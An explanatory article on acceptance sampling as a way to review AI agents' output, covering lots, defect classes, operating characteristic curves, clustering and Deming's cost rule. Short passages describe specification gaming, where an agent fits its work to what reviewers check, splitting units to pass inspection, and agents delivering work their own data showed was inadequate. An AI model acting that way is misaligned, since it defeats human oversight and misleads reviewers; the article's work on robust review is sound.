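# Acceptance sampling for work that AI agents produce faster than people can review it

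## Why reviewers sample, and what acceptance sampling is

Acceptance sampling is a statistical method for deciding whether to accept or reject a whole batch of work after inspecting only part of it. An inspector draws items at random, counts the faulty ones, and rejects the batch if the count exceeds a limit chosen beforehand. Telephone engineers developed the method between the world wars, the US military used it when buying ammunition, and manufacturers still use it on incoming goods. It has lately come up for reviewing the work of AI agents, which are programs built on language models that carry out long tasks with little supervision. These agents now produce so much code and so many summaries and records that the people responsible for the work cannot read it all.

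### The shortage of reviewers

Software firms have the best records of the problem. Programmers submit their work as pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code), and the hosting system logs who reviewed each one before it was merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. They reached that target in the tenth month. By then, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored. The number of pull requests was 3.1 times its early 2025 level, but the number of reviewers was only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer had about twice the load.

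The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%. The 68% overstates how closely people were reviewing, because much of it consists of approvals without comment. The share of pull requests on which a human reviewer wrote something fell from about 39% to 21%. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but silently approved roughly twice as many as before.

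It is harder to say whether the code got worse. He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality: the share of pull requests that undo an earlier change fell slightly. But a change is undone only when somebody notices a fault, and a surge in new pull requests lowers the share anyway, as they point out. Their figures are consistent with the lost review having done little, but also with damage that has yet to surface. They also studied only one company, which was unusually keen on AI tools and did not cap its spending on them.

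Data from open-source software is broader but less detailed. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) counted reviews on 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular repositories on the code-hosting site GitHub. They found that 61% had no recorded review, 23% were reviewed only by other agents, and people visibly took part in reviewing the remaining 16%. If a maintainer reads a pull request and merges it without comment, the study classes it as unreviewed because there is no record of the review.

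The 61% also doesn't show that people neglect agents' work in particular. In repositories with pull requests from both agents and human programmers, 71% of the agents' pull requests had a recorded review, against 65% of the humans', and people took part in about 30% of each. Plenty of human code was merged after only a quick glance before agents arrived, and this habit becomes a bigger problem as agents raise the volume.

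There is little settled practice on how much people should review when they cannot read everything. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026), which deals with human ratings of language models' answers, states that "no widely adopted methodology exists for determining how many items require human review". Some researchers already take random samples of what their agents produce. In *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026), which studied 40 software systems and used AI agents for part of the analysis, two reviewers checked every item from the smaller steps and a random sample of up to 40 items per system from the two largest. Acceptance sampling requires both a random sample and a rule, written down before anyone looks, for how many faults in the sample will lead reviewers to reject the whole batch.

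### Lots, samples and acceptance numbers

Suppose an agent reads a company's contracts and delivers 1,000 summaries of them every week, and the company's reviewers have time to check 80.

The US Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989), better known as MIL-STD-105E, contains most of the terms needed for this case. Each summary is a *unit*, the thing a reviewer inspects and judges as a whole. The week's 1,000 summaries form a *lot*, which the company accepts or rejects together. A *defect* is one failure to meet a stated requirement, such as a wrong termination date. A *defective* is a unit with at least one defect, so a summary with five wrong dates counts as one defective.

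The reviewers draw their 80 summaries at random, so every summary in the lot has the same chance of selection. If they took the first 80 files in the folder, or 80 that the agent chose, those summaries might be better or worse than the rest in ways nobody can calculate, and the count would describe only those 80.

A *sampling plan* consists of two numbers, the sample size n and the acceptance number c. Under the plan (80, 2), for example, reviewers check 80 of the 1,000 summaries. If they find two or fewer defectives, the company accepts all 1,000, including the 920 that nobody has read. If they find three or more, it rejects all 1,000, including the ones the reviewers found to be fine. The company need not delete a rejected lot. In factories, inspectors commonly check every unit in a rejected lot and remove the bad ones.

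The main purpose of acceptance sampling is to decide whether to accept a lot, not to estimate its quality, according to NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, a page in the engineering statistics handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Under this plan, a lot passes with two defectives in a sample of 80. That is 2.5% of the sample, but the true figure for all 1,000 summaries could easily be 1% or 4%.

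So the decision can be wrong by chance. The *producer's risk* is the chance of rejecting a good lot, and the *consumer's risk* is the chance of accepting a bad one. In manufacturing, these risks fall on different firms. A company that both runs the agent and relies on its summaries bears both. Rejecting a good lot could lead to a needless week of checking, and accepting a bad one could lead someone to miss a contract deadline because they trusted a faulty summary.

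### Reading an operating characteristic curve

How large the risks are depends on how bad the lot really is, which the reviewers do not know. The way round this is to calculate the chance of acceptance for every defect rate the lot might have. Plotted against the defect rate, these chances form the plan's *operating characteristic curve*. If p is the true defect rate, the chance of acceptance is

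$$P_a(p)=\sum_{k=0}^{c}\binom{n}{k}\,p^{k}(1-p)^{n-k}$$

Each term of the sum is the probability of finding exactly k defectives among n units, and the sum runs over every count that leads to acceptance. With the plan (80, 2) and a defect rate of 1%, the chance of finding no defectives is about 45%, of finding one about 36%, and of finding two about 14%. Together that makes about 95%. The same sum for other rates gives the rest of the curve:

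| True defect rate | Defectives expected in the sample of 80 | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.4 | 99.2% |
| 1% | 0.8 | 95.3% |
| 2% | 1.6 | 78.4% |
| 3% | 2.4 | 56.8% |
| 4% | 3.2 | 37.5% |
| 5% | 4.0 | 23.1% |
| 6.5% | 5.2 | 10.1% |
| 10% | 8.0 | 1.1% |

This binomial formula treats the 80 summaries as independent draws from a process that produces defective summaries at a constant rate. For a finite lot of 1,000 with exactly ten defective summaries, the exact chance of acceptance is 96.1%, while the formula gives 95.3%. The difference is too small to matter here.

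An ideal curve would drop straight from certain acceptance to certain rejection at the highest tolerable defect rate, but only a faultless check of all 1,000 summaries would produce it. With a sample of 80, the curve slopes down gradually. Reviewers will usually accept very good lots and reject very bad ones, but a lot with a defect rate around 3% has close to an even chance of acceptance.

Two points on the slope have names. The *acceptable quality level*, or AQL (newer standards say "acceptance quality limit"), is the worst average defect rate, over a series of lots, that counts as satisfactory. If the company sets it at 1%, the plan (80, 2) has a producer's risk of just under 5% at that level. The *limiting quality*, which older texts call the lot tolerance percent defective, or LTPD, is a defect rate that the plan should seldom accept. It is often set at the rate where a lot has a 10%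 chance of being accepted, which for this plan is about 6.5%. NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan* explains that the producer wants a high chance of acceptance at the AQL and the consumer wants a very low one at the LTPD. The gap between 1% and 6.5% is wide because reviewers read only 80 summaries.

The AQL does not guarantee the quality of the lots that pass, though people often read it that way. In the example, a lot with 4% defectives, four times the AQL, passes more than a third of the time. In a note to its definition, the Department of Defense said that the AQL alone does not give the chance that an individual lot will pass, and that users must look at the curve for that. It added that setting an AQL gives a contractor no right to supply any defective unit.

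The protection comes largely from repeated inspection. If the agent's defect rate stays at 4%, the chance that four weekly lots in a row are accepted is only about 2%. The standards build on this with *switching rules*, which make inspection stricter or lighter based on the results of earlier lots.

All of these figures assume that a reviewer who opens a defective summary recognises it as defective. The share of defective summaries that reviewers recognise is their *sensitivity*. If they catch only half, a lot with a true defect rate of 4% looks like a lot with a rate of 2%, and its chance of acceptance under the same plan rises from 37.5% to 78.4%. One way to measure sensitivity is to plant known faults, called *seeded defects*, among the inspected units and count how many the reviewers find.

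### From telephone parts to ISO 2859

Harold Dodge, who worked on inspection for AT&T's manufacturing arm, Western Electric, wanted to know how many items inspectors had to check in a lot of materials. According to *Introduction Historical Background*, the opening chapter of an online quality control textbook, he and Harry Romig had working tables by 1927 and published them in the *Bell System Technical Journal* in 1941. If a sample contained more defective items than the tables allowed, inspectors checked the entire lot and removed the defective ones. Vandenbemden (2024), in *Brief History of ANSI/ASQ Z1.4*, traces the ideas of producer's risk, consumer's risk and lot tolerance percent defective (LTPD) to the same group at Bell Laboratories, AT&T's research arm.

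American industry was slow to adopt these methods because most engineers thought their own situation was different. The Second World War changed their minds. Ammunition had to be sampled, since test-firing every bullet would leave none to ship, and without any testing the army might discover the faulty ones in battle. In 1942 Dodge and Romig completed a set of inspection tables for the US Army's Ordnance Department, which assumed that each supplier would send a continuing stream of lots. If a supplier's quality fell below the acceptable quality level (AQL), the army tightened inspection, and the supplier had to bear the cost of the lots that were sent back.

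After the war, MIL-STD-105A combined work from the Army, the Navy and a statistical research group at Columbia University. NIST dates it to 1950. Revisions B, C, D and E followed in 1958, 1961, 1963 and 1989. A joint working group from Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States wrote version D, according to the preface to the Department of Defense's *MIL STD 105D* (1963). The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) adopted version D as Z1.4 in 1971, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) adopted it with minor changes as ISO 2859 in 1974.

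The Department cancelled 105E on 27 February 1995, but its civilian copies are still in use. The cancellation notice, EverySpec's *MIL-STD-105E (Notice 1), Military Standard* (1995), referred future buyers to Z1.4, which the Department adopted for its own use the same day. The current edition of Z1.4 dates from 2003, and the American Society for Quality reaffirmed it in 2018. The third edition of the international standard, ISO 2859-1, ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), appeared in January 2026. It added a procedure for skipping the inspection of some lots from producers with a good record, and it replaced the printed operating characteristic curves with instructions for drawing one's own. Vandenbemden (2026), in *Third Revision of ISO 2859-1*, reports plans to revise Z1.4 following the ISO revision.

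### The transfer to machine output

None of these standards limits the method to physical objects. The scope clause of 105E lists operations or services, data or records, and administrative procedures alongside raw materials and components, and the list is explicitly not exhaustive. ISO also describes the 2026 edition as suitable for records and administrative procedures. A week's worth of contract summaries is a set of records, so the company in the example can apply the standard to them. Two reviewers may still disagree about what makes a summary defective, whereas inspectors using the same gauge mostly agree about which parts are defective.

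Tian Pan's July 2026 essay *Acceptance Sampling for Agent Output*, published on tianpan.co, is the most direct proposal to apply the method to agents' work. Klie and colleagues had already recommended it for checking annotated data. Pan starts with a team whose agents opened forty pull requests in a week. The team read the six that touched payment code, skimmed a few more and merged the rest once the automated tests passed. Pan objects that this kind of review favors large and familiar changes, though a small configuration change can do as much harm. It also gives the team no defect rate to track, so nobody would know if the rate doubled the next month.

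Pan would instead treat one workflow's output over a day or a week as a lot, agree on an AQL for each type of output, and inspect a random sample. If the sample fails, people review the rest of the lot and audit the workflow's recent output. The suggested AQLs range from 4% for cosmetic faults in documentation to 0.1% for wrong refund decisions. A small sample can't reliably enforce the 0.1% limit. If 1% of a lot is defective, ten times that AQL, a plan that samples 80 units and rejects the lot on a single defective would still accept it about 45% of the time.

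The essay is a practitioner's proposal and reports no trial. Its argument relies on comparing a fleet of agents to a production line. The comparison holds for the arithmetic, because the binomial formula applies regardless of who or what made the units, but it is weaker on incentives. ISO says its scheme is meant to push the producer to keep quality up through the "economic and psychological pressure of lot non-acceptance". An agent loses no money on a rejected lot. Any pressure falls on the people who configure and pay for the agent, and they may or may not be able to improve its work.

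A pass can also mean less than it seems to even when no agent is trying to beat the test. *LLM Agents as Suppliers of Physical System Models* (2026) treats agents as suppliers whose simulation models must pass a client's acceptance test. On four synthetic tasks, two agent configurations passed in every repetition. Passing showed that a model reproduced the client's measurements within the range those measurements could resolve, but it didn't show that the physics was correct, and a model that creates energy out of nothing could pass.

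Agents can also come to fit their work to the test. *Specification gaming* is behaviour that meets the literal requirements of a task or check while defeating its purpose. A *gaming agent* does this to an inspection, whether or not it intends to. For instance, it might get right the dates and party names that reviewers always look up but neglect the clauses they rarely read.

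## Defining the unit, the lot and a defect in agent work

Reviewers cannot apply a plan such as (80, 2) until the company has decided what counts as one summary, which summaries belong in the same lot, and what makes a summary defective. Each decision can greatly change the defect count even when the agent's work stays the same, so the company should write down all three before anyone draws a sample.

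### Choosing the unit

The Department of Defense's MIL-STD-105E leaves the choice of unit open. A unit can be a single article, a pair, a length, an area or an operation, and it need not be the unit in which the supplier makes or ships the product. For code, the unit could be a line, a file, a pull request or a completed task.

Lines are easy to count but hard to judge, because whether a line is right usually depends on the lines around it. An agent can also lower its defect rate per line by writing more lines. A reviewer can read a file on its own, but one change often touches several files, and the fault may lie in how they fit together. Pull requests make better units because someone already has to accept or reject each one as a whole. But their sizes vary widely, and whoever opens a pull request decides where it begins and ends. A completed task, such as a repaired login page, comes closest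 to what the company asked for. It also takes the longest to check, and an agent that finishes 40 tasks a week doesn't produce enough in that time for a sample of 80.

Parts that depend on each other should stay in one unit. For this reason, *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (Klie, Haladjian and colleagues, 2024) advises sampling whole sentences or images rather than single labels. The same applies to contract summaries. If each summary has ten fields, such as the parties, the dates and the payment terms, and the agent gets 50 of the week's 10,000 fields wrong, the error rate is 0.5% per field. If the errors fall independently, about 4.9% of summaries contain at least one wrong field (1 − 0.995¹⁰) and are defective. Under the plan (80, 2), this week's work passes 99% of the time when the unit is a field, but only about 24% of the time when it is a summary.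 Sampling by summary also checks ten times as many fields, because 80 summaries contain 800 fields.

The errors may well not be independent. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026), a paper on errors in industrial uses of language models, gives the same power formula but treats it as a rough guide, because a model that misreads a constraint early tends to get wrong everything that depends on it. If the 50 wrong fields were all the fields in five summaries, only 0.5% of the summaries would be defective. A company that knows its defect rate per field therefore can't work out the rate per summary without looking at whole summaries.

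An agent or its operator can also change the defect rate by splitting units. Say 4% of the 1,000 summaries are defective, and the agent starts delivering a separate cover sheet with each one. If the cover sheets are always right and each counts as a unit, the lot now has 2,000 units, of which 2% are defective. The lot's chance of acceptance rises from 37.5% to 78.4%. A new template that puts the party names in their own file would have the same effect, even if nobody intended it.

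Merging units usually raises the defect rate, because a single fault makes the whole merged unit defective, but merging only some of them can lower it. Suppose the 40 defective summaries all come from a few clients with heavily amended contracts, and the operator starts delivering those summaries in bundles of ten. The lot then has four defective bundles among 964 units, a rate of 0.4%, and passes more than 99% of the time.

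The company can prevent both by tying the unit to something the agent does not control. Each contract received is one unit, however many files the agent delivers for it. For code, the unit is the request that somebody wrote before the agent started. The software company that He and colleagues studied set its productivity target in merged pull requests, a number engineers could raise by splitting the same work into smaller pieces.

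### Keeping a lot uniform

Under MIL-STD-105E, a lot should, as far as practical, contain units of a single type, "manufactured under essentially the same conditions", and at about the same time. For an agent, that means tasks of the same type, done with the same model version, prompt and tools within a period such as a week.

Suppose the week's 1,000 contracts include 900 in English, with 9 defective summaries, and 100 in German, with 31. The overall defect rate is 4%, and any lot with that rate will pass a random sample of 80 about 37.5% of the time. Neither decision makes much sense, because accepting the lot means relying on German summaries that are wrong almost a third of the time, and rejecting it means rechecking 900 English summaries, 99% of which are right. If the company split the summaries into two lots by language and took a sample of 80 from each, the English lot would pass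 about 95% of the time and the German lot would certainly fail.

However, the reviewers have time to read only one sample of 80, not two. If they split the week into five lots and read 16 summaries from each, they could accept a lot only when they found no defectives, and a lot with a 4% defect rate would still pass 52% of the time. So the company shouldn't split its work into more lots than it has reason to. As a compromise, the Department of Defense allows inspectors to keep one lot and sample its parts in proportion to their size, which here means 72 English summaries and 8 German ones. This ensures that the sample includes German contracts, though eight summaries are too few to judge them separately.

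A change of model version is a good reason to start a new lot, even if the new version is supposed to be better. *Two Truths and A Lie?* (2026) tested off-the-shelf language models on judging the quality of engineering requirements, and newer generations did not consistently beat older ones. A change of agent framework, the software that organises a model's steps and tools, is also a good reason. *Benchmarking LLM-based agents for single-cell omics analysis* (2025) combined eight language models with three frameworks and found that the most frequent types of error varied between frameworks. After such a change, the agent might make as many errors as before, but in places where reviewers have not learned to look.

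Prompts, tools and inputs also belong on the list. *When Agents Fail* (2026), a classification of faults in agents, includes unclear or incomplete prompts, badly chosen tools, and input data in an unexpected format. A company that switches from text files to scanned contracts has changed the conditions of production even if the agent stays the same.

None of these studies measured a running workflow's defect rate before and after a change, so they don't show which changes matter most. A cautious rule is to start a new lot whenever anyone changes the model, the prompt, the tools or the source of the contracts, unless the change cannot affect the content, as with a new font. If the change comes on a Wednesday, the summaries from Monday and Tuesday form one lot and the rest of the week's form another. To apply the rule, the company must record the model version and prompt used for each summary.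 If a provider can update a model without changing its name, the company should ask for a fixed version.

Repairs also start a new lot. MIL-STD-105E allows inspectors to sample during production. If they reach the rejection number before the lot is complete, they reject the part already made, the producer corrects the cause, and a new lot begins.

### Classes of defect

Defects such as a misspelt name and a missed deadline do very different amounts of damage. The Department of Defense sorts defects into three classes. This table gives shortened definitions from MIL-STD-105E, with an example of each class for contract summaries.

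| Class | Definition | Example in a contract summary |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Likely to endanger people who use or depend on the product, or to stop a major item such as a ship from doing its job | Gives the last day for cancelling as 30 June instead of 31 March, in a contract that otherwise renews for five years |
| Major | Likely to cause failure, or to make the unit materially less usable for its purpose | Leaves out the clause that lets the supplier raise prices |
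| Minor | Unlikely to make the unit materially less usable | Spells the supplier's name in two different ways |

The military definition of a critical defect concerns physical danger, which contract summaries seldom cause. A reasonable equivalent for summaries is a defect that causes serious harm the company can no longer undo by the time somebody notices. A summary with several kinds of defects belongs to the class of its most serious defect.

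With a single limit for all classes, the plan (80, 2) would reject a lot if the sample had three summaries with misspelt names, but accept it if the sample had two with wrong cancellation dates. MIL-STD-105E therefore allows a separate AQL for each group of defects, and inspectors apply the switching rules to each class independently. The company might accept a lot only if the sample contains no critical defectives, at most two major ones and at most seven minor ones. Inspectors can use the same 80 summaries for all three counts.

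Each separate limit adds another chance of rejecting a good lot. If each limit alone would reject a good lot 5% of the time and the three counts were independent, about 14% of good lots would fail. A lot that passes a limit of zero may still contain defects, since a sample of 80 can easily miss a rare one.

A fault's class should depend partly on how easily a reader would notice it. In *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (2026), human experts divided an agent's errors into loud ones, which crash the simulation, and silent ones, which leave plausible but incorrect results. All five runs of a task about lithium ions contained silent errors when the agent used the basic configuration. The stronger models made two loud errors and no silent ones on a task that simulated copper deposition. A blank cancellation date is a loud error because the reader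 will look the date up. A wrong date in the right format is silent, so the company might reasonably class it as critical and the blank as major.

Reviewers can also count defects instead of defective summaries. If one summary in a sample of 80 has five wrong dates, another has one, and the rest have none, then 2.5% of the sample is defective, but it has 7.5 defects per hundred units. MIL-STD-105E permits either measure. The percentage suits work that a single defect makes useless, while the defect count is better when every defect takes work to repair.

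### Writing criteria that reviewers can share

"The summary is accurate" is a poor criterion, because one reviewer will fail a summary over a rounded price and another will pass it. "The termination date matches the signed contract or, if there are amendments, the latest signed amendment" is better because it names the fact to check and the document to check it against. The company should also write down what it expects when the contract gives no date, how much rounding it allows, and which class a mismatch belongs to.

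A loosely worded criterion can also fail good work. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) re-scored an experiment in which several agents planned a trip together, some of them deliberately given false facts such as the wrong destination. The automated judge had counted an agent's report of a teammate's mistake as a hallucination. Similarly, a contract summary might correctly note that a cover letter gives 30 June while the contract says 31 March. The criterion should therefore cover only the dates that the summary presents as true.

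If a language model drafts the criteria, somebody who uses the summaries needs to check the draft. *Validating Multi-Model AI-Generated Acceptance Criteria in Requirements Engineering* (2026) warns that generated criteria can omit important constraints or add unsupported assumptions. The agent doing the work should also have the finished criteria. In *LLM Agents as Suppliers of Physical System Models*, the most common failure was that agents delivered models even though their own data showed that the fit was not yet good enough. When the researchers gave the agents an explicit acceptance criterion, the agents compared their work with it.

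There is some evidence that detailed criteria help judges agree. *Can LLMs Generate User Stories and Assess Their Quality?* (2025) compared language models' ratings of short software requirements with human experts' ratings. When given the complete codebook, several models scored above 0.8 on Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance on which 1 is perfect. This result covers agreement between models and people, and two human reviewers using the same codebook might agree more or less closely.

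Reviewers can also agree perfectly on a criterion that doesn't test what matters. Any two reviewers would give the same answer on whether every field is filled in, but a summary full of wrong dates would pass. *VerusEval* (2026) examined specifications that language models had written for Verus, a tool that checks by mathematical proof whether a program meets its specification. The specifications that Verus accepted allowed correct program behaviour about 91% of the time on average, against 78% for those whose proofs failed. But the researchers could prove fewer than half of the accepted specifications equivalent to the reference versions.

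Some qualities are hard to judge as a clear pass or fail, such as whether a summary is easy to follow or emphasises the right clauses. Suppose 1% of the summaries are plainly defective and another 3% are borderline. A lenient reviewer would count 1% as defective and a strict one 4%, so the chance of acceptance under (80, 2) would be 95% with the lenient reviewer and 37.5% with the strict one.

Written definitions reduce this problem but don't remove it. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) used three language models to screen out unusable mathematics problems by judging each one against written criteria, such as whether it had enough information to be solvable. The researchers then reviewed all 1,616 disagreements by hand and overturned the majority verdict in 26.2% of them. Many disputes concerned missing diagrams or unusual answers, such as an undefined slope, which even a careful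 definition could easily fail to cover.

Those researchers asked only whether a problem met a minimum standard, not how good it was. The company could likewise replace "is the summary clear?" with "could a contract manager act on it without opening the contract?" It should also name one person to settle disputes, and add each ruling to the criteria so that the next reviewer decides the same way. If reviewers still disagree often, the company should collect ratings for that quality and track their average instead of using a pass-or-fail plan.

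### Clustering and effective sample size

Defects in agents' work can come in groups. If an agent misreads one client's standard contract, it may get every contract on that template wrong. Errors can also build up within a session. Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, found that a model makes more errors when its own earlier errors are in the text it is working from, and that it performs better when it sees less of this history. The effect disappears when models reason at length before answering, as *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) notes in its summary of the finding. Dividing the work among several models may not help much, because different models tend to make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that this tendency is stronger among more accurate models and among models from the same developer.

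When errors occur in groups, reviewers learn less from sampling in groups. Suppose the 1,000 contracts come from 100 clients with ten contracts each. Reading one client's ten summaries together is quicker, so the reviewers pick eight clients at random and read all their summaries. They still read 80 summaries, but if the first two for a client are wrong in the same way, the other eight probably are too, and reading them adds little.

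Hund, Bedrick and Pagano (2015), in *Choosing a Cluster Sampling Design for Lot Quality Assurance Sampling Surveys*, give the standard correction for this loss. If n is the number of units in the sample, m the number from each group, and ρ the correlation between units in the same group, the effective sample size is roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

The correlation ρ is 0 when one unit's result gives no information about the others in its group, and 1 when all the units in a group have the same result. The formula comes from the variance of the measured defect rate, which is p(1−p)/n for independent units. In a group, each unit also has a covariance of ρp(1−p) with each of the m−1 others. These covariances multiply the variance by 1+(m−1)ρ, called the *design effect*.

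For eight groups of ten with ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so 80 summaries give about as much information as 80/5.5, or about 15, independent ones. One can use the beta-binomial distribution, which lets the defect rate vary from group to group, to calculate the chance of acceptance under the plan (80, 2) for such a sample. Hedt-Gauthier, Mitsunaga and colleagues (2013) use the same distribution to design plans for grouped samples in *The effect of clustering on lot quality assurance sampling*.

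| True defect rate | Acceptance, 80 drawn at random | Acceptance, 8 groups of 10 with ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 89% |
| 4% | 37.5% | 59% |
| 6.5% | 10% | 41% |

The company rejects more than twice as many good lots and accepts lots at the limiting quality of 6.5% four times as often. Most clients' summaries are fine, but a few clients have very bad ones, so a sample of eight clients can easily include none of the bad ones, or one that is enough to get the lot rejected.

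Nobody appears to have measured ρ for contract summaries, and the values for other work with language models vary widely. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) reports 0.077 for repeated agent runs on the same facts. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), models' 2,400 answers to 120 prompts had a correlation of 0.258 within each prompt, so they were worth about 407 independent answers. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found correlations between 0.50 and 0.93 when models rated the same item ten times, so ten ratings were worth fewer than two independent ones. The 80 summaries, in eight groups of ten, would be worth about 47 independent summaries if ρ were 0.077 and about 24 if it were 0.258. All these correlations come from repeated attempts at the same question, and summaries of ten different contracts may be less alike.

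Work on distinct items also clusters. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) corrected standard errors for exam questions that share a reading passage, which tripled the standard error on one test but raised it by only 10% on another. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (Russo, 2026) found that in public code repositories, the within-repository correlation was 0.27 for rejections of agents' pull requests and 0.13 for rejections of human ones. But a rejection is not necessarily a defect, and these correlations are on an underlying statistical scale, so they can't be used directly in the formula.

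A simple random draw across the whole lot avoids the problem. If the reviewers pick 80 of the 1,000 summaries regardless of client, about 57 of the 100 clients will appear, most of them once. The chance of acceptance then depends only on how many of the 1,000 summaries are defective, not on which clients they belong to. As Klie and colleagues point out, inspection happens after the work is finished, so the draw is independent of how the errors arose. The company can still expect its defect rate to vary more from week to week when errors come in groups.

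Sometimes a random draw is too expensive. Hedt-Gauthier and colleagues designed checks on household records kept by community health workers in Rwanda, where an inspector had to travel to each village. They wanted to distinguish record sets with 5% errors from those with 25%, with at most a 10% risk of getting it wrong, and assumed a correlation of 0.1 between errors in the same worker's records. Twenty records were enough if each came from a different worker, but with only two workers the inspectors needed 136. Because travel cost far more than checking another household, the cheapest plan in one of their scenarios used 45 records from three workers. Contract reviewers can open any file from their desks, so they save very little by sampling several files from the same client. If they must work client by client, they should take as few summaries as possible from each and include more clients.

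## Deciding between full review, no review and sampling

Once the company has defined a summary, a lot and a defect, it has to decide whether to read a sample of the summaries, read all of them, or read none and deal with mistakes as they surface. W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician known for his work on quality in Japanese industry, argued that if the producer's defect rate is steady, the cheapest choice is always to inspect either everything or nothing. His argument is sound, so the case for sampling depends on how steady the agent's defect rate is and how well the company knows it.

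### What a sample reveals about the unread summaries

The statistical objection to sampling goes back to a result that Alexander Mood published in 1943. Suppose the agent has a 4% chance of getting each summary wrong, independently of the others. Reviewers draw 80 of the week's 1,000 summaries at random.

1. The reviewers choose without knowing which summaries are wrong, so each of the 80 they read and each of the 920 they leave has the same 4% chance of being defective.
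2. The summaries are independent of one another, so the results for the 80 have no bearing on the 920, just as 80 tosses of a coin have no bearing on the next 920.
3. The expected number of defectives among the 920 is therefore 0.04 × 920, or about 37, whether the reviewers found none in their sample or eight.

Under the plan (80, 2), the company would accept this agent's work in about 37.5% of weeks and reject it in the rest. On average, the unread summaries would be equally bad in accepted and rejected weeks. An agent with a steady error rate stays at one point on the operating characteristic curve, so its lots don't differ in underlying quality and chance determines which ones the company accepts.

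The textbook *Statistical Quality Control* has a smaller example. A producer's goods average 4% defective, with the defectives spread among the lots by chance. Inspectors take five units from each lot of 50 and reject the lot if any of the five is defective. They reject 18.5% of the lots, but the lots they accept are still 3.6% defective on average. The improvement comes entirely from the five inspected units, which are all good in an accepted lot. The other 45 still contain an average of 1.8 defectives, which is 3.6% of 50.

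A sample gives some information about the lot because the lot includes the sample. *The Validity of Sampling Theory* (Barnett, 1991) makes this point in reply to Allison and Ude, two of the critics who go further and claim that a sample gives none. If reviewers find r defectives in a sample of n from a lot of N, the expected number in the whole lot is r + (N − n)p. Finding five instead of none raises the estimate for the example from about 37 to about 42. However, the sample reduces the variance of that estimate by only n/N, or 8%, the share of the lot that the reviewers have read. If they correct the five faulty summaries, all the remaining defects are among the 920 unread ones, about which they have learned nothing. Barnett therefore agrees with Mood that, when a process is stable, inspectors have no good reason to use the sample to decide whether to check the remainder.

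If defects are independent and occur at a constant, known rate, reviewers learn as little as possible from a sample about the summaries they haven't read. This result is easy to miss because the usual formula for the curve assumes independence, which makes independent defects sound ideal for sampling. The method needs the sample to be drawn independently of which summaries are defective.

### Deming's all-or-none rule

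Deming's rule compares two costs. Let k₁ be the cost of inspecting one unit and k₂ the cost of letting one defective through. If reviewers inspect n of the N units and correct every defect they find, the expected cost is

$$C(n)=nk_1+(N-n)pk_2=Npk_2+n(k_1-pk_2)$$

Each extra inspection changes the total by the same amount, k₁ − pk₂. If that amount is negative, every further inspection saves money and the company should inspect everything. If it is positive, the company should inspect nothing. No number in between can be cheaper than both extremes. The break-even point is

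$$p=\frac{k_1}{k_2}$$

Suppose reading a summary costs $10 of a reviewer's time, and each defective summary that gets through costs the company $400 on average. The break-even defect rate is then 10/400, or 2.5%. At a steady rate of 1%, reading none of the week's 1,000 summaries costs $4,000 in undetected defects, and reading all of them costs $10,000 in reviewers' time. At a steady 4%, reading none costs $16,000 and reading all still costs $10,000. If the reviewers read 80 summaries and accept the rest whatever they find, the total cost is $4,480 at the 1% rate and $15,520 at the 4% rate.

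*Inspecting Supplier Material* (SPC for Excel, 2005) gives two examples from Deming's book *Out of the Crisis*. A television maker paid $0.30 to test each incoming circuit and $30 to repair a finished set with a bad one, so testing broke even at a defect rate of 1%. The company tested every circuit, although only 0.015% were defective. A department store paid $0.25 to check a transaction and $500 to correct a mistake later, so checking broke even at an error rate of 0.05%. The actual rate was 0.1%, so the store should have checked every transaction. The television maker could have skipped testing at that same rate because its mistakes cost much less to fix.

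In Deming's version, a final test catches every product with a bad part, so k₂ is the known cost of a repair. Contract summaries get no such test. A wrong cancellation date may cost nothing if nobody relies on it, or another five years' fees. Baudin (2017), in *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives*, calls the rule logically unimpeachable but says that most of k₂ is damage to a company's reputation, which is hard to price. Puntel (1995), in *Sampling Plan for Incoming Material Inspection at Sanden*, a study of a maker of car air-conditioning compressors, says that an uncertain analyst may be tempted to set k₂ too high, which makes full inspection the usual answer. A wrong guess can change the decision. If the true cost in the example is $200 instead of $400, the break-even rate is 5%, and an agent with a steady rate of 4% needs no review.

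The equation also assumes that reviewers catch every defect in the units they inspect. If they catch only a fraction s of defects, inspecting a unit saves spk₂ on average, and the break-even rate rises to k₁/(sk₂). If they catch half, full review is worthwhile only when the defect rate is above 5%.

The company may also be unable to get full review at the assumed price. Its reviewers can read 80 summaries a week, so checking all 1,000 would take more than twelve times the staff. If outside lawyers charged $30 a summary, full review would break even at a defect rate of 7.5%. A company that can't afford the review its agent needs should improve the agent or give it less work. Cutting a steady defect rate from 4% to 1% would save $6,000 a week compared with reading everything, which would pay for a good deal of work on prompts and tools.

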